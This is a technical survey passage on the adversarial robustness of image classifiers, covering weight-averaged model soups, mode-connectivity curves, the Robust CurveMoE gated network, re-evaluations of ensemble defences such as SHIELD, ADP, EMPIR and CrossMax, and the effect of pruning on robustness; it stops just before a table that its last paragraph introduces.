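A gated system with three complete specialists stores three networks and must run all of them if its gate uses soft weights. Specialists with the same architecture can share weights to reduce storage and computation. One approach averages their weights into a single network. Another uses one network for most of the computation and keeps separate copies of only a few layers. Both run about as fast as a single network, but neither has clearly outperformed a jointly trained network of the same size.

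### Averaging weights instead of outputs

A model soup averages each weight across several networks to make a single network, whereas an ensemble averages the networks' outputs. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, an image network pre-trained on pictures with captions, 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. The best of these networks classified 80.38% of test images correctly, and a soup of all 72 scored 79.97%. A "greedy" soup, which adds a network only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, reached 81.03%. An ordinary ensemble reached 81.19%, but it has to run every member on every image.

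Averaging weights fails for networks that start from different random weights. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of such networks on CIFAR-10 and tested weighted averages of each pair. The worst average had an error of 66% for a Wide ResNet-28-10 and 90%, no better than guessing, for the older VGG-16.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can fail partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network's first neuron responds to horizontal edges and its second to vertical edges, and another network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. The two networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights produces two identical neurons, each a mix of the horizontal and vertical detectors, and the layer can no longer distinguish the two kinds of edge.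 Research described in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) suggests that separately trained networks often lie in one low-loss region once their neurons are reordered to match.

Fine-tuning from a common start keeps the neurons aligned. Sharing only the first passes of training can be enough, according to results that *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) reviews. Robust networks need this alignment too. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), mixing an ordinary vision transformer with an independently trained robust one immediately lowered accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Mixing worked when the two versions shared all their weights except those in small added parts called adapters.

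### Soups of norm specialists

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, made soups from specialists for different norms. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, then fine-tuned one copy against ℓ2 and another against ℓ1 for ten passes each. If θ∞, θ₂ and θ₁ are the weights of the three networks, the soup is

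θ = w∞ · θ∞ + w₂ · θ₂ + w₁ · θ₁, where w∞ + w₂ + w₁ = 1

Moving the mixture from θ∞ towards θ₁ gradually reduced ℓ∞ robustness and increased ℓ1 robustness. A defender can therefore adjust the balance between them without retraining, which joint training doesn't allow.

The best soup reached 42.0% union accuracy at the usual radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, compared with 47.2% for a network trained with MAX. MAX trains a network to resist the worst of the three attacks, whereas a soup's averaged network is never itself trained to resist attacks. The best soup contained no ℓ2 specialist, which fits Croce and Hein's argument that robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ largely covers ℓ2. For pairs of more similar norms (ℓ2 with either of the others), soups did about as well as joint training.

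Some soups beat a specialist on the attack it was fine-tuned on. The highest ℓ2 robustness came from a mixture, not from the network fine-tuned on ℓ2. On ImageNet, the best ℓ∞ robustness came from a weight above 1 for θ∞ and a negative weight for θ₂, such as 1.2 · θ∞ − 0.2 · θ₂, which moves the network away from the ℓ2 specialist.

Croce and colleagues also used soups to adapt to new kinds of images. They mixed three robust ImageNet networks with an ordinary one and tested the mixtures on eight versions of ImageNet, including sketches and corrupted photographs. For each version, they tried 460 mixtures on about 1,000 labelled images and kept the best. Mean accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 60.0% for an ensemble of the same four networks. A single soup for all eight versions reached only 59.5%, so the advantage came from knowing which kind of image to expect. A defender can't know this if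 the attacker can pick a different perturbation type for each image.

### A curved path between two specialists

Although the straight line between two independently trained networks passes through poor ones, Garipov and colleagues found curved paths on which accuracy stays nearly constant. This property is called mode connectivity. Their simplest smooth path is a quadratic Bézier curve. Between an ℓ1 specialist and an ℓ∞ specialist it is

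φ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · B + t² · θ∞

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and B is a third set of weights, the bend, which pulls the path away from the straight line. The formula gives the ℓ1 specialist at t = 0 and the ℓ∞ specialist at t = 1. At t = 0.5, the network's weights are 25% θ₁, 50% B and 25% θ∞.

Training changes only the bend. For each batch of images, the procedure picks a random t, builds the network φ(t), computes its loss and adjusts B to reduce that loss. Afterwards, every value of t gives a usable network without further training.

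Training the bend on unaltered images does not preserve robustness. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, connected an ℓ∞ specialist and an ℓ2 specialist this way and found low robust accuracy along the path. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already described such a barrier. Wang, Li and Liu removed it by attacking φ(t) with MSD, which uses the most damaging norm at each step, and training the bend on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the best network on the new path scored 48.2% against ℓ∞ and 48.6% against ℓ2 at a radius of 1, compared with 48.6% and 45.9% for a network trained with MSD in the usual way.

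In *Robust CurveMoE*, Xu Zhang and Ren Wang measured how robustness changes along such a path for a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy against ℓ1 perturbations was higher near the ℓ1 specialist, and likewise for ℓ∞. Accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations peaked at two points, both away from the ends of the path.

### Deploying one network from the curve

The simplest way to use the curve is to pick its most balanced network. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (Wang, Li and Hero, 2024) does this with efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC). ERMC trains an ℓ∞ specialist, retrains a copy against ℓ1 for ten passes, and then trains the curve's bend for 50 passes. Retraining a copy instead of training a second specialist from scratch cut computation time by about 36%. ERMC then measures ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracy along the curve, takes the lower of the two at each point, and deploys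 the network where it is highest.

ERMC can also average the outputs of several networks from the curve. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The last column gives the lowest single-norm accuracy under AutoAttack.

| System | Unaltered images | Union under PGD | Lowest under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 81.35 | 38.35 | 37.87 |
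| E-AT | 79.3 | 41.08 | 41.41 |
| ERMC, one network | 82.66 | 41.94 | 43.97 |
| ERMC, three networks | 79.61 | 45.27 | 42.88 |
| ERMC, five networks | 79.41 | 51.41 | 49.33 |

The single ERMC network beat E-AT by less than a point in union accuracy but was over three points more accurate on unaltered images. The ensembles' much higher scores come from PGD, which overstates their robustness. Union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack for any one norm, so it is at most 42.88% for three networks and 49.33% for five. The three-network ensemble is therefore at most about a point ahead of the single network's reported figure, and it takes three times as much computation to run.

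The five-network result is harder to explain. Its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks is 49.33%, higher than the 46.02% of a network trained on ℓ∞ alone. But *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* found little gain from ensembles of this kind, because adversarial images transfer between similar networks. The published results also contain an error. The ℓ∞-trained baseline has a union accuracy of 21.85% but an ℓ1 accuracy of 16.61%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same attacks.

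### Separate copies of a few layers

Robust CurveMoE (Zhang and Wang, August 2026) uses several networks from the curve as specialists. It connects an ℓ1 specialist to an ℓ∞ specialist, trains the bend with MSD on all three norms, then builds a gated network in four steps.

1. **Choose the specialists.** For sampled values of t, measure accuracy on validation images under each norm and note the lowest. Keep only the networks whose lowest accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the best. From these, take the best network for unaltered images and the best for each norm.
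2. **Choose the layers to copy.** Rank the layers by the average squared gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to their weights. The top three layers each get four copies, one from each specialist.
3. **Share the rest.** Take all other layers from the network on the curve whose weights are closest on average to those of the four specialists.
4. **Add gates and fine-tune.** Each copied layer gets its own gate, which selects one of the four copies (top-1 routing). Further training changes only the copies and the gates, with a weight of 0.6 on the MSD loss and 0.4 on the loss for unaltered images.

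The limit in the first step guards against an attack on the gate. Suppose three networks on the curve have these accuracies:

| Network | ℓ1 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 36 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 22 | 36 | 19 | 19 |
| C | 24 | 35 | 18 | 18 |

The best worst-case accuracy is 19%, and any network below 17% is excluded. This rules out A, even though it is the most robust to ℓ1 attacks, so C becomes the ℓ1 specialist. If an ℓ∞ attacker gets an image sent to the ℓ1 specialist, its accuracy against the attack is now 18% instead of 15%.

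Each gate selects a copy of its layer independently, so an image can pass through the ℓ1 copy of one layer and the ℓ∞ copy of the next. Three layers with four copies each give 4³ = 64 possible routes. Most of these combinations don't correspond to any network on the original curve, so the system needs fine-tuning.

### Training only part of the bend

Zhang and Wang also reduced the cost of the curve by training only 30% of the bend's weights and leaving the rest at their starting values. They proved that the best loss achievable this way exceeds the loss after full training by at most

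(L / 2) · D²

where L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and D is the distance the frozen weights would have moved in full training. If L is 10 and D is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.05 higher. D is unknown until full training is complete, so they train the weights with the largest squared gradients at the start. This is a heuristic, because a weight with a small initial gradient may still move far later.

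Training only the selected 30% of the weights gave an average ℓ∞ accuracy of 16.4% along the CIFAR-100 curve, close to the 16.8% from full training and well above the 12.4% from training a random 30%. It also reduced the curve's training time by 36%. Training 50% of the weights reduced it by almost as much, 35%, probably because most of the time goes into computing attacks, which still have to pass through the whole network.

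The effect on total training time is smaller. On CIFAR-100, the specialists at the two ends train for 150 passes, the bend for 50 and the finished system for another 50. If each end trains separately for 150 passes, and an MSD pass takes twice as long as a single-norm pass, as in Croce and Hein's timings, the saving is about 7% of the total.

### Results and the attack on the gates

Zhang and Wang compared Robust CurveMoE with MSD and ERMC. They used a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, with radii of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, with radii of 75, 2 and 4/255. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

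| Dataset and method | Unaltered images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72 | 24.85 | 33.16 | 17.63 | 15.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65 | 17.42 | 35.90 | 18.32 | 15.86 |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 28.40 | 36.48 | 19.71 | 18.23 |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90 | 62.10 | 49.80 | 38.20 | 35.84 |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22 | 42.18 | 50.68 | 40.46 | 37.52 |
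| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.58 | 67.62 | 54.34 | 41.96 | 39.65 |

Robust CurveMoE leads in every column, by more than two points in union accuracy on both datasets. But Zhang and Wang do not say whether AutoAttack could use gradients to make the gates select the wrong copies. In their formula, a copied layer outputs only the selected copy's result, without multiplying it by the gate's score, so no gradient reaches the gate.

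They did run one attack on both the gates and the copies. Within the ℓ∞ radius, it pushes the gates towards the ℓ1 copies and raises those copies' classification loss. Accuracy fell to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, compared with 19.71% and 41.96% under AutoAttack at the same norm and radius.

Any image the system misclassifies under this attack also counts as a failure in the union test. If the two figures describe the whole system, as they appear to, its union accuracy is at most 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is lower than both baselines, which have no gates to exploit. On ImageNet-100, the lead over ERMC shrinks to at most 0.7 points, less than the reported variation between runs. Union accuracy may be lower still, since an attacker could also steer ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks to unsuitable copies.

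The same attack shows that AutoAttack can be misleading here. When Zhang and Wang relaxed the limit on specialists from 2 to 10 points on ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 41.96% to 47.53% under AutoAttack but fell from 38.18% to 15.67% under the targeted attack. The strict limit therefore protects the system, although the looser one looks better in ordinary tests.

### Was the comparison equal in size?

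Zhang and Wang give no parameter counts and did not compare Robust CurveMoE with an ordinary network of the same size. ViT-Tiny has about 5.5 million weights, with about 0.3 million in each layer they copy. Three extra copies of three layers add roughly 2.7 million, so Robust CurveMoE stores nearly 50% more weights than the original network. It still runs only one copy of each layer, so the computation for each image barely increases.

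This difference may matter, because adding capacity helped. Copying five layers instead of three raised union accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.23% to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.65% to 42.93% on ImageNet-100. Copying seven layers brought no further gain and increased training time on CIFAR-100 from 14.6 to 35.5 hours.

Robust CurveMoE also gets a round of fine-tuning after the curve is finished, which ERMC does not, so some of its gain may come from the extra training. Comparing it with the best single network from the curve, given wider layers instead of copies and fine-tuned for the same number of passes, would separate the benefit of the gates from the benefits of size and training time.

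Two common aids for training gates, warming them up first and adding a loss term that encourages even use of the copies, each changed union accuracy by less than a point on either dataset. Pavlitska and colleagues had seen routing collapse onto a few overused blocks even with one such loss term. That collapse may be less likely here because the copies start out as different networks that are already robust, but Zhang and Wang do not report how often the gates select each copy.

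## Why have many ensemble defences failed under stronger tests?

Several prominent ensemble defences lost most of their reported robustness under adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence. Like many defences, they relied on the idea that an ensemble is hard to fool because a single change to the image has to mislead several different networks at once. Most of them dealt only with small pixel changes, so they failed even before an attacker switched to another perturbation type.

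### One attack on the combined output

An ensemble turns an image into one set of class scores, so an attacker with access to all its members can run PGD on it as if it were one large network. The perturbation needed to fool the ensemble may be larger than for a single network, but often not by much.

Suppose that K networks each favour the correct class by a lead m, and that an ℓ2 change can reduce each lead at a rate of at most G near the image. A change of size m/G then fools any one of them. If the directions in which they are most sensitive are all at right angles, the average lead falls at a rate of at most G/√K, and fooling the ensemble takes a change of size

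√K · m / G

If the networks in an ensemble are most sensitive in perpendicular directions, the perturbation needed to fool the ensemble is about 1.7 times as large for three networks as for one, and three times as large for nine. If the networks are all most sensitive in the same direction, the ensemble is no harder to fool than one of them. Directions that partly oppose each other would help more than perpendicular ones, but it is difficult to train networks to have them.

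Undefended networks have very little robustness to begin with. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, fooled one on CIFAR-10 with an average ℓ2 change of only 0.11. If several such networks had gradients at right angles to each other, the change needed to fool them all would grow roughly with the square root of their number. Three networks would raise it to 0.19, and it would take about 21 to reach the usual radius of 0.5.

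### Combining weak defences

He and colleagues wanted to know whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations:

- **Feature squeezing** runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the predictions differ too much.
- **Class specialists** are 20 MNIST classifiers that each know only some of the ten digits. They vote together with one classifier that knows all ten, and low agreement counts as a sign of an attack.
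- **Three detectors**, which other researchers had published separately, each look for adversarial images in a different way. The system rejects an image if any of them flags it.

In its designers' reported tests, feature squeezing correctly sorted 99.74% of a half-clean, half-attacked test set, but the attacker didn't know about the defence. He and colleagues tested with an attacker who did, and defeated all three combinations. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes they needed.

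| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Class specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack on the whole feature-squeezing system needed a smaller change to the image than the attack on its colour-reduction step alone. The detector flags images with high disagreement scores, but the adversarial images had a lower average score than ordinary ones (0.168 compared with 0.225).

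In the ensemble of class specialists, the members' weaknesses overlapped. To get a wrong digit accepted with full confidence, an attacker has to fool 11 classifiers, the general one and the ten specialists that cover that digit. If the classifiers' weaknesses lay at right angles to each other, this would take a change about 3.3 times as large as for one network, but 1.8 times was enough. The detectors' weaknesses overlapped too. Over 90% of the images that evaded either of the two trained detectors also evaded the third, which relies on a statistical estimate of what normal images look like. Attacks on the third detector transferred to the trained ones only about 20% of the time.

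He and colleagues considered all these changes small, but feature squeezing made the attacker's task harder. Its MNIST figure of 4.76 is more than twice the ℓ2 radius of 2 used in later studies, and its CIFAR-10 figure is slightly above the usual radius of 0.5. The evidence against the three detectors is clearer, since their figure of 0.18 is well below 0.5. Like robust accuracies, all these figures are only upper limits.

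*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) also found that ensembles that transform the input were less robust than expected against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

### SHIELD and what the attacker knows

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) used JPEG compression to remove adversarial noise. It splits an ImageNet picture into 8×8-pixel blocks and compresses each one at a randomly chosen quality. The predicted label is then the majority vote of four networks, each retrained on images of a different JPEG quality.

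Under a single-step ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 4/255, SHIELD scored 59.29%, compared with 18.40% for an undefended network. Under a multi-step attack, it scored 65.63%, compared with 7.49%. A multi-step attack normally does more damage than a single-step one, so SHIELD's higher score under the multi-step attack was a warning sign. Das and colleagues had computed both attacks on the undefended network, and changes that fit one network closely often transfer poorly to others.

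A year later, five of SHIELD's designers helped re-evaluate it in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019). The paper tested SHIELD against PGD attacks with a radius of 16/255 and varied what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker has | SHIELD's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3 |
| The type of network only, with no knowledge of the defence | 38.1 |
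| Knowledge of the defence and four self-trained substitute networks | 21.4 |
| Knowledge of the defence and one of SHIELD's four networks | 20.3 |
| Everything | 1.7 |

The radius was four times as large as in the 59.29% result, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Within the reappraisal, though, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 1.7% when the attacker knew the defence and its weights. The rounding in JPEG compression and the majority vote have no useful gradients, but the attacker could replace both with smooth approximations.

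Cornelius and colleagues also found a mistake in the original evaluation. The code cropped each image to its centre before classifying it, and the attacks didn't allow for this. Cropping accounted for much of the reported robustness.

They then tried making the four networks less alike by training each from scratch instead of retraining copies of one network. The average cosine similarity between their weights fell from 0.64 to 0.42. An attacker aiming for a particular wrong class now succeeded on 48.9% of images, down from 64.3%. But accuracy under attack rose only from 1.7% to 2.2%, so the attacker could still cause some kind of error almost every time.

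### Training the members to disagree

Another approach is to make the members differ on purpose. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three small ResNet-20 networks together with a method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It rewards the ensemble for

α · H + β · log(V²)

H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes. V measures how differently the members distribute their probability over the wrong classes. For two members, V² is 0 if they favour the same wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they favour entirely different ones. Ideally, each of three members on CIFAR-10 would favour three of the nine wrong classes that the other two don't. All three can still predict the correct class, so accuracy on unaltered images doesn't fall.

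Pang and colleagues expected an attack on one network in their ensemble to transfer poorly to the others. Their ensemble was 48.4% accurate under PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, about a third of the usual size, while an ordinary ensemble was 23.4% accurate.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested the released networks at the same radius. Larger steps alone reduced accuracy to 26%. Using 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and restarting from new random points reduced it to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%.

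The original attack stopped too early. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, so from the original image it could reach the edge of the permitted region only if every step went in the same direction. The original tests included several attacks, but three were close variants of one another with the same ten steps, so they shared this weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues also thought it suspicious that the ADP ensemble beat an adversarially trained one, by 30.4% to 27.8% at a radius of 0.02. These two figures come from different attacks. Under PGD, Pang and colleagues reported that adversarial training was ahead, by 32.8% to 30.4%. But ADP was ahead under the other three attacks they ran on both, for example by 31.0% to 27.8% under a variant of PGD without the random start, so there was still reason for suspicion.

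### Mixing high and low precision

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) is an ensemble of one 32-bit network and two quantized networks that use at most 4 bits per number. Earlier studies had found low-precision networks harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. A majority vote was meant to combine their robustness with the 32-bit network's accuracy. The two quantized networks add less than 25% to the computation and memory.

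On CIFAR-10, Sen and colleagues reported that EMPIR raised average accuracy over four attacks from 11.58% to 26.78%. Most of this gain came from one attack, where accuracy rose from 13.38% to 48.51%. Under PGD, accuracy rose only from 10.69% to 13.55%. An attacker would choose PGD, so the average greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

Even EMPIR's PGD figure was too high. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. EMPIR's accuracy fell to 1.5% with changes of at most 0.031, whereas the original tests had allowed up to 0.1. The average only approximates a majority vote, but it was close enough for the attack to work.

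The original results suggested a problem with the tests. At a radius of 0.1, about three times the usual size, PGD should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero, but Sen and colleagues measured 10.69%. They measured a lower accuracy, 8.52%, for a network trained to resist PGD.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Averaging the members' predictions lets one badly fooled member dominate the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to prevent this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* with CrossMax, a new way of combining predictions. Their ensemble is a single ResNet-152 with a separate classifier attached to each of several layers. Its input is a stack of copies of the image at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts applied.

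CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the members. It then takes the median score for each class. When the members are layers of a single network, it instead takes a fixed rank, such as the third-highest score. Suppose two members give "dog" a score of 2 and "frog" 0, while a fooled member gives "dog" 0 and "frog" 10. The averages are 1.3 for "dog" and 3.3 for "frog", so averaging wrongly predicts "frog". After CrossMax's subtractions, the scores are 0, 0 and −10 for "dog" and −2, −2 and 0 for "frog". The medians are 0 and −2, so CrossMax predicts "dog".

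Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training added, the figures were 78% and 51%, higher than those of any earlier defence. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Robust networks often have this property, so these changes seemed to support the result.

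In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used the official code to train the version of the defence without adversarial training, then attacked it on 100 test images. The table gives its accuracy in percent as the attacks improved.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
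| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Best combination of attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The third attack was designed against a different ensemble, which averages its members, yet it did far more damage to the real system than a direct attack. CrossMax was therefore obscuring the gradient. The random noise obscured it further, and averaging over many random draws of the noise helped the attacker. A check of the original attack would have revealed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues modified the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial input nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

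An earlier version of the re-test reported accuracy near zero, but its attack had a serious error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the permitted change from the previous round's result, so the changes could total as much as 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

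Fort also ran a properly limited attack on a stronger version of the defence and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than 13.6% but less than half the accuracy originally claimed. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the adversarially trained networks behind the 78% and 51% figures because they weren't public.

Fort argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence because they also change what people see. When a lecture audience had to choose from a short list of classes, most people chose the same label as the network, which was road for an altered house and mountain for an altered sea. But the test covered only two images, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of the image changes in their own successful attacks had no recognizable content.

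### Transferred attacks and attacks on the whole ensemble

An ensemble can do well against attacks computed on other networks (transferred attacks) and still fail against an attacker who has access to all its members. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mainly addresses transferred attacks, which are common in practice because many companies keep their networks' weights secret.

DVERGE trains each member on the others' weaknesses. It takes a picture, say of a ship, and alters it slightly until one member's internal response resembles its response to a dog. The other members then learn to classify the altered picture as a ship. If f_i is the member in training, it minimizes the average of

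Σ over j ≠ i of L(f_i(x′_j), y)

where x′_j is the picture altered to mislead member j, and y is its correct label. The members take turns, and no member trains on images that mislead itself. It can therefore keep its own fragile features as long as the others don't share them.

In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that broke one member also broke another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. For a method that pushes the members' gradients in different directions, over 80% of attacks transferred between two members. DVERGE was also the most accurate of these methods under transferred attacks, in a test that counted an image as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 altered versions of it.

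Yet Yang and colleagues described DVERGE's robustness to white-box attacks as "still quite low". The √K calculation suggests why. Even if the members' weaknesses are entirely separate, an attacker needs a change only about 1.7 times as large to defeat three members as to defeat one, and a tiny change defeats a single undefended network. A low rate of transfer between members is therefore poor evidence that an ensemble is robust to an attack on all of them together.

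Secrecy also gives limited protection. Against SHIELD, an attacker who trained substitute models did almost as well as one who had a real member of the ensemble. Yang and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract information about a hidden network, and they recommend adversarial training against white-box attacks.

### When ensembles do become more robust

Ensembles can gain real robustness if adversarial training treats them as one model and attacks their combined output, as in the second stage of MoRE. Yang and colleagues trained five ResNet-20 networks this way. Under white-box attacks with larger radii, this ensemble was more robust than DVERGE, with or without adversarial training, but DVERGE with adversarial training did better on unaltered images and transferred attacks. Yang and colleagues attribute the combined method's lower white-box robustness to the networks' limited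 capacity, because fragile features use some of the capacity that robust features need.

Pang and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.02 from 6.6% to 32.8%, and that adding ADP raised it to 36.2%. These figures come from the same ten-step attack that overstated ADP's robustness, so the extra 3.4 points are uncertain. Neither study compared its ensemble with a single adversarially trained network of the same total size, so the gains may come from the training alone. *CARE* (2024), which reviewed ensembles for security applications, concluded that it was still unclear whether ensembles increase robustness.

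There is some theoretical support for combining networks. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proved that two networks together make fewer errors on average than one, whether the ensemble averages their outputs or takes the higher score for each class. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The networks are multilayer perceptrons, a simple type without the convolutional layers of most image classifiers. Their loss must not curve too sharply, and their weights must stay within certain limits.
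- The result covers only "ambiguous pairs", which are two similar examples from different classes.
- With a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one example of a pair correctly with a fairly high score, and wrongly puts the other in the same class with a lower score.
- The remaining classes all get low scores.

The third assumption explains why averaging helps. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 while the other gives it 0.45, so the second network is narrowly wrong. The average is 0.575, so the ensemble is right. Deng and Mu used the theory to design a training method that takes images that fool the whole ensemble and divides them among its members. They report improvements of up to 17% from adding it to existing ensemble defences, including ADP and DVERGE.

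The theorem doesn't give the size of the error reduction. It also concerns a fixed set of examples, whereas an attacker can choose the input after studying the ensemble. If the attacker lowers the second network's probability for the correct class from 0.45 to 0.20 and leaves the first at 0.70, the average falls to 0.45 and the ensemble is wrong. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the networks' mistakes are mild.

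## What does compressing a network do to its robustness?

The best current pruning methods can remove 95% of the weights from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network while preserving nearly all its robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Robustness usually drops more when pruning removes whole filters, when it leaves only 1% of the weights, or when the network was trained on a harder dataset such as ImageNet.

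### Why studies disagree

Published findings on pruning seem to contradict each other. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, describe one study in which removing a large share of a network's weights, smallest first, preserved ordinary accuracy but greatly reduced robustness. In another, structured pruning made ordinarily trained networks about as robust as adversarial training does.

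Some of the disagreement comes from how robustness was tested. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a study with a conclusion like the second one used only a single-step attack, which can badly overstate robustness.

Robustness also depends on what the pruning removes. Piras and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four published methods, each in an unstructured and a structured version. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, after 90% pruning.

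| Method | Single weights removed | Whole filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40 | 41.59 |
| RADMM | 43.68 | 37.30 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.56 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 44.30 |

Three of the four did worse when they removed whole filters, the kind of pruning that makes networks run faster on ordinary hardware. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes another comparison in which unstructured pruning did best and filter pruning did worst.

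Retraining may matter more than the number of weights removed. Dangarikar and Merkel adversarially trained a small network on MNIST, removed its smallest weights and retrained it. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, its accuracy was 91.2% without pruning and 89.6% after 80% pruning. To imitate hardware faults, they also set random weights of the unpruned network to zero without retraining. Zeroing 80% of them left accuracy at 11.3%, close to guessing. MNIST is a lenient test of pruning, though, since Tramèr and Boneh's robust MNIST network relied on only three filters in its first layer.

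*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning alone improves certified robustness in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to control something by trial and error. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee about how much harm an attack can do. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights were removed. Beyond that, the robot became worse at its ordinary task.

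In a simple version of the argument, setting a weight to zero can only lower the sum of the absolute weights feeding into a neuron, and that sum limits how far an ℓ∞ attacker can move the neuron's output. A network with no weights left would be perfectly robust by this measure, but useless, because its output would not depend on its input. Retraining also lets the remaining weights grow, so the guarantee may no longer hold afterward.

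### Concentrated weights and sensitive directions

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the overall size of a layer's weights stays fixed but a few neurons or directions hold most of it. Such a layer is easy to compress because the other neurons or directions contribute little.

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Its singular values measure how much it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The analysis uses three quantities:

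- ‖W‖∞, the largest amplification of an ℓ∞ change, which is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding into one neuron
- ‖W‖₂, the largest amplification of an ℓ2 change, which is the largest singular value
- ‖W‖_F, the overall size, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights and also of all squared singular values

Suppose one layer has singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has (2, 0, 0, 0). Both have an overall size (Frobenius norm) of 2. The first layer preserves the size of an ℓ2 change of 0.5 in any direction. The second removes changes along three directions and doubles them along the fourth, so an attacker who finds that direction can turn a change of 0.5 into 1.0.

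Concentrating the weights in one neuron has a similar effect on ℓ∞ attacks. The next table shows three layers, each with four inputs, four neurons and an overall size of 2. The last column gives the most an attacker can change any neuron's output by shifting each input by 0.03.

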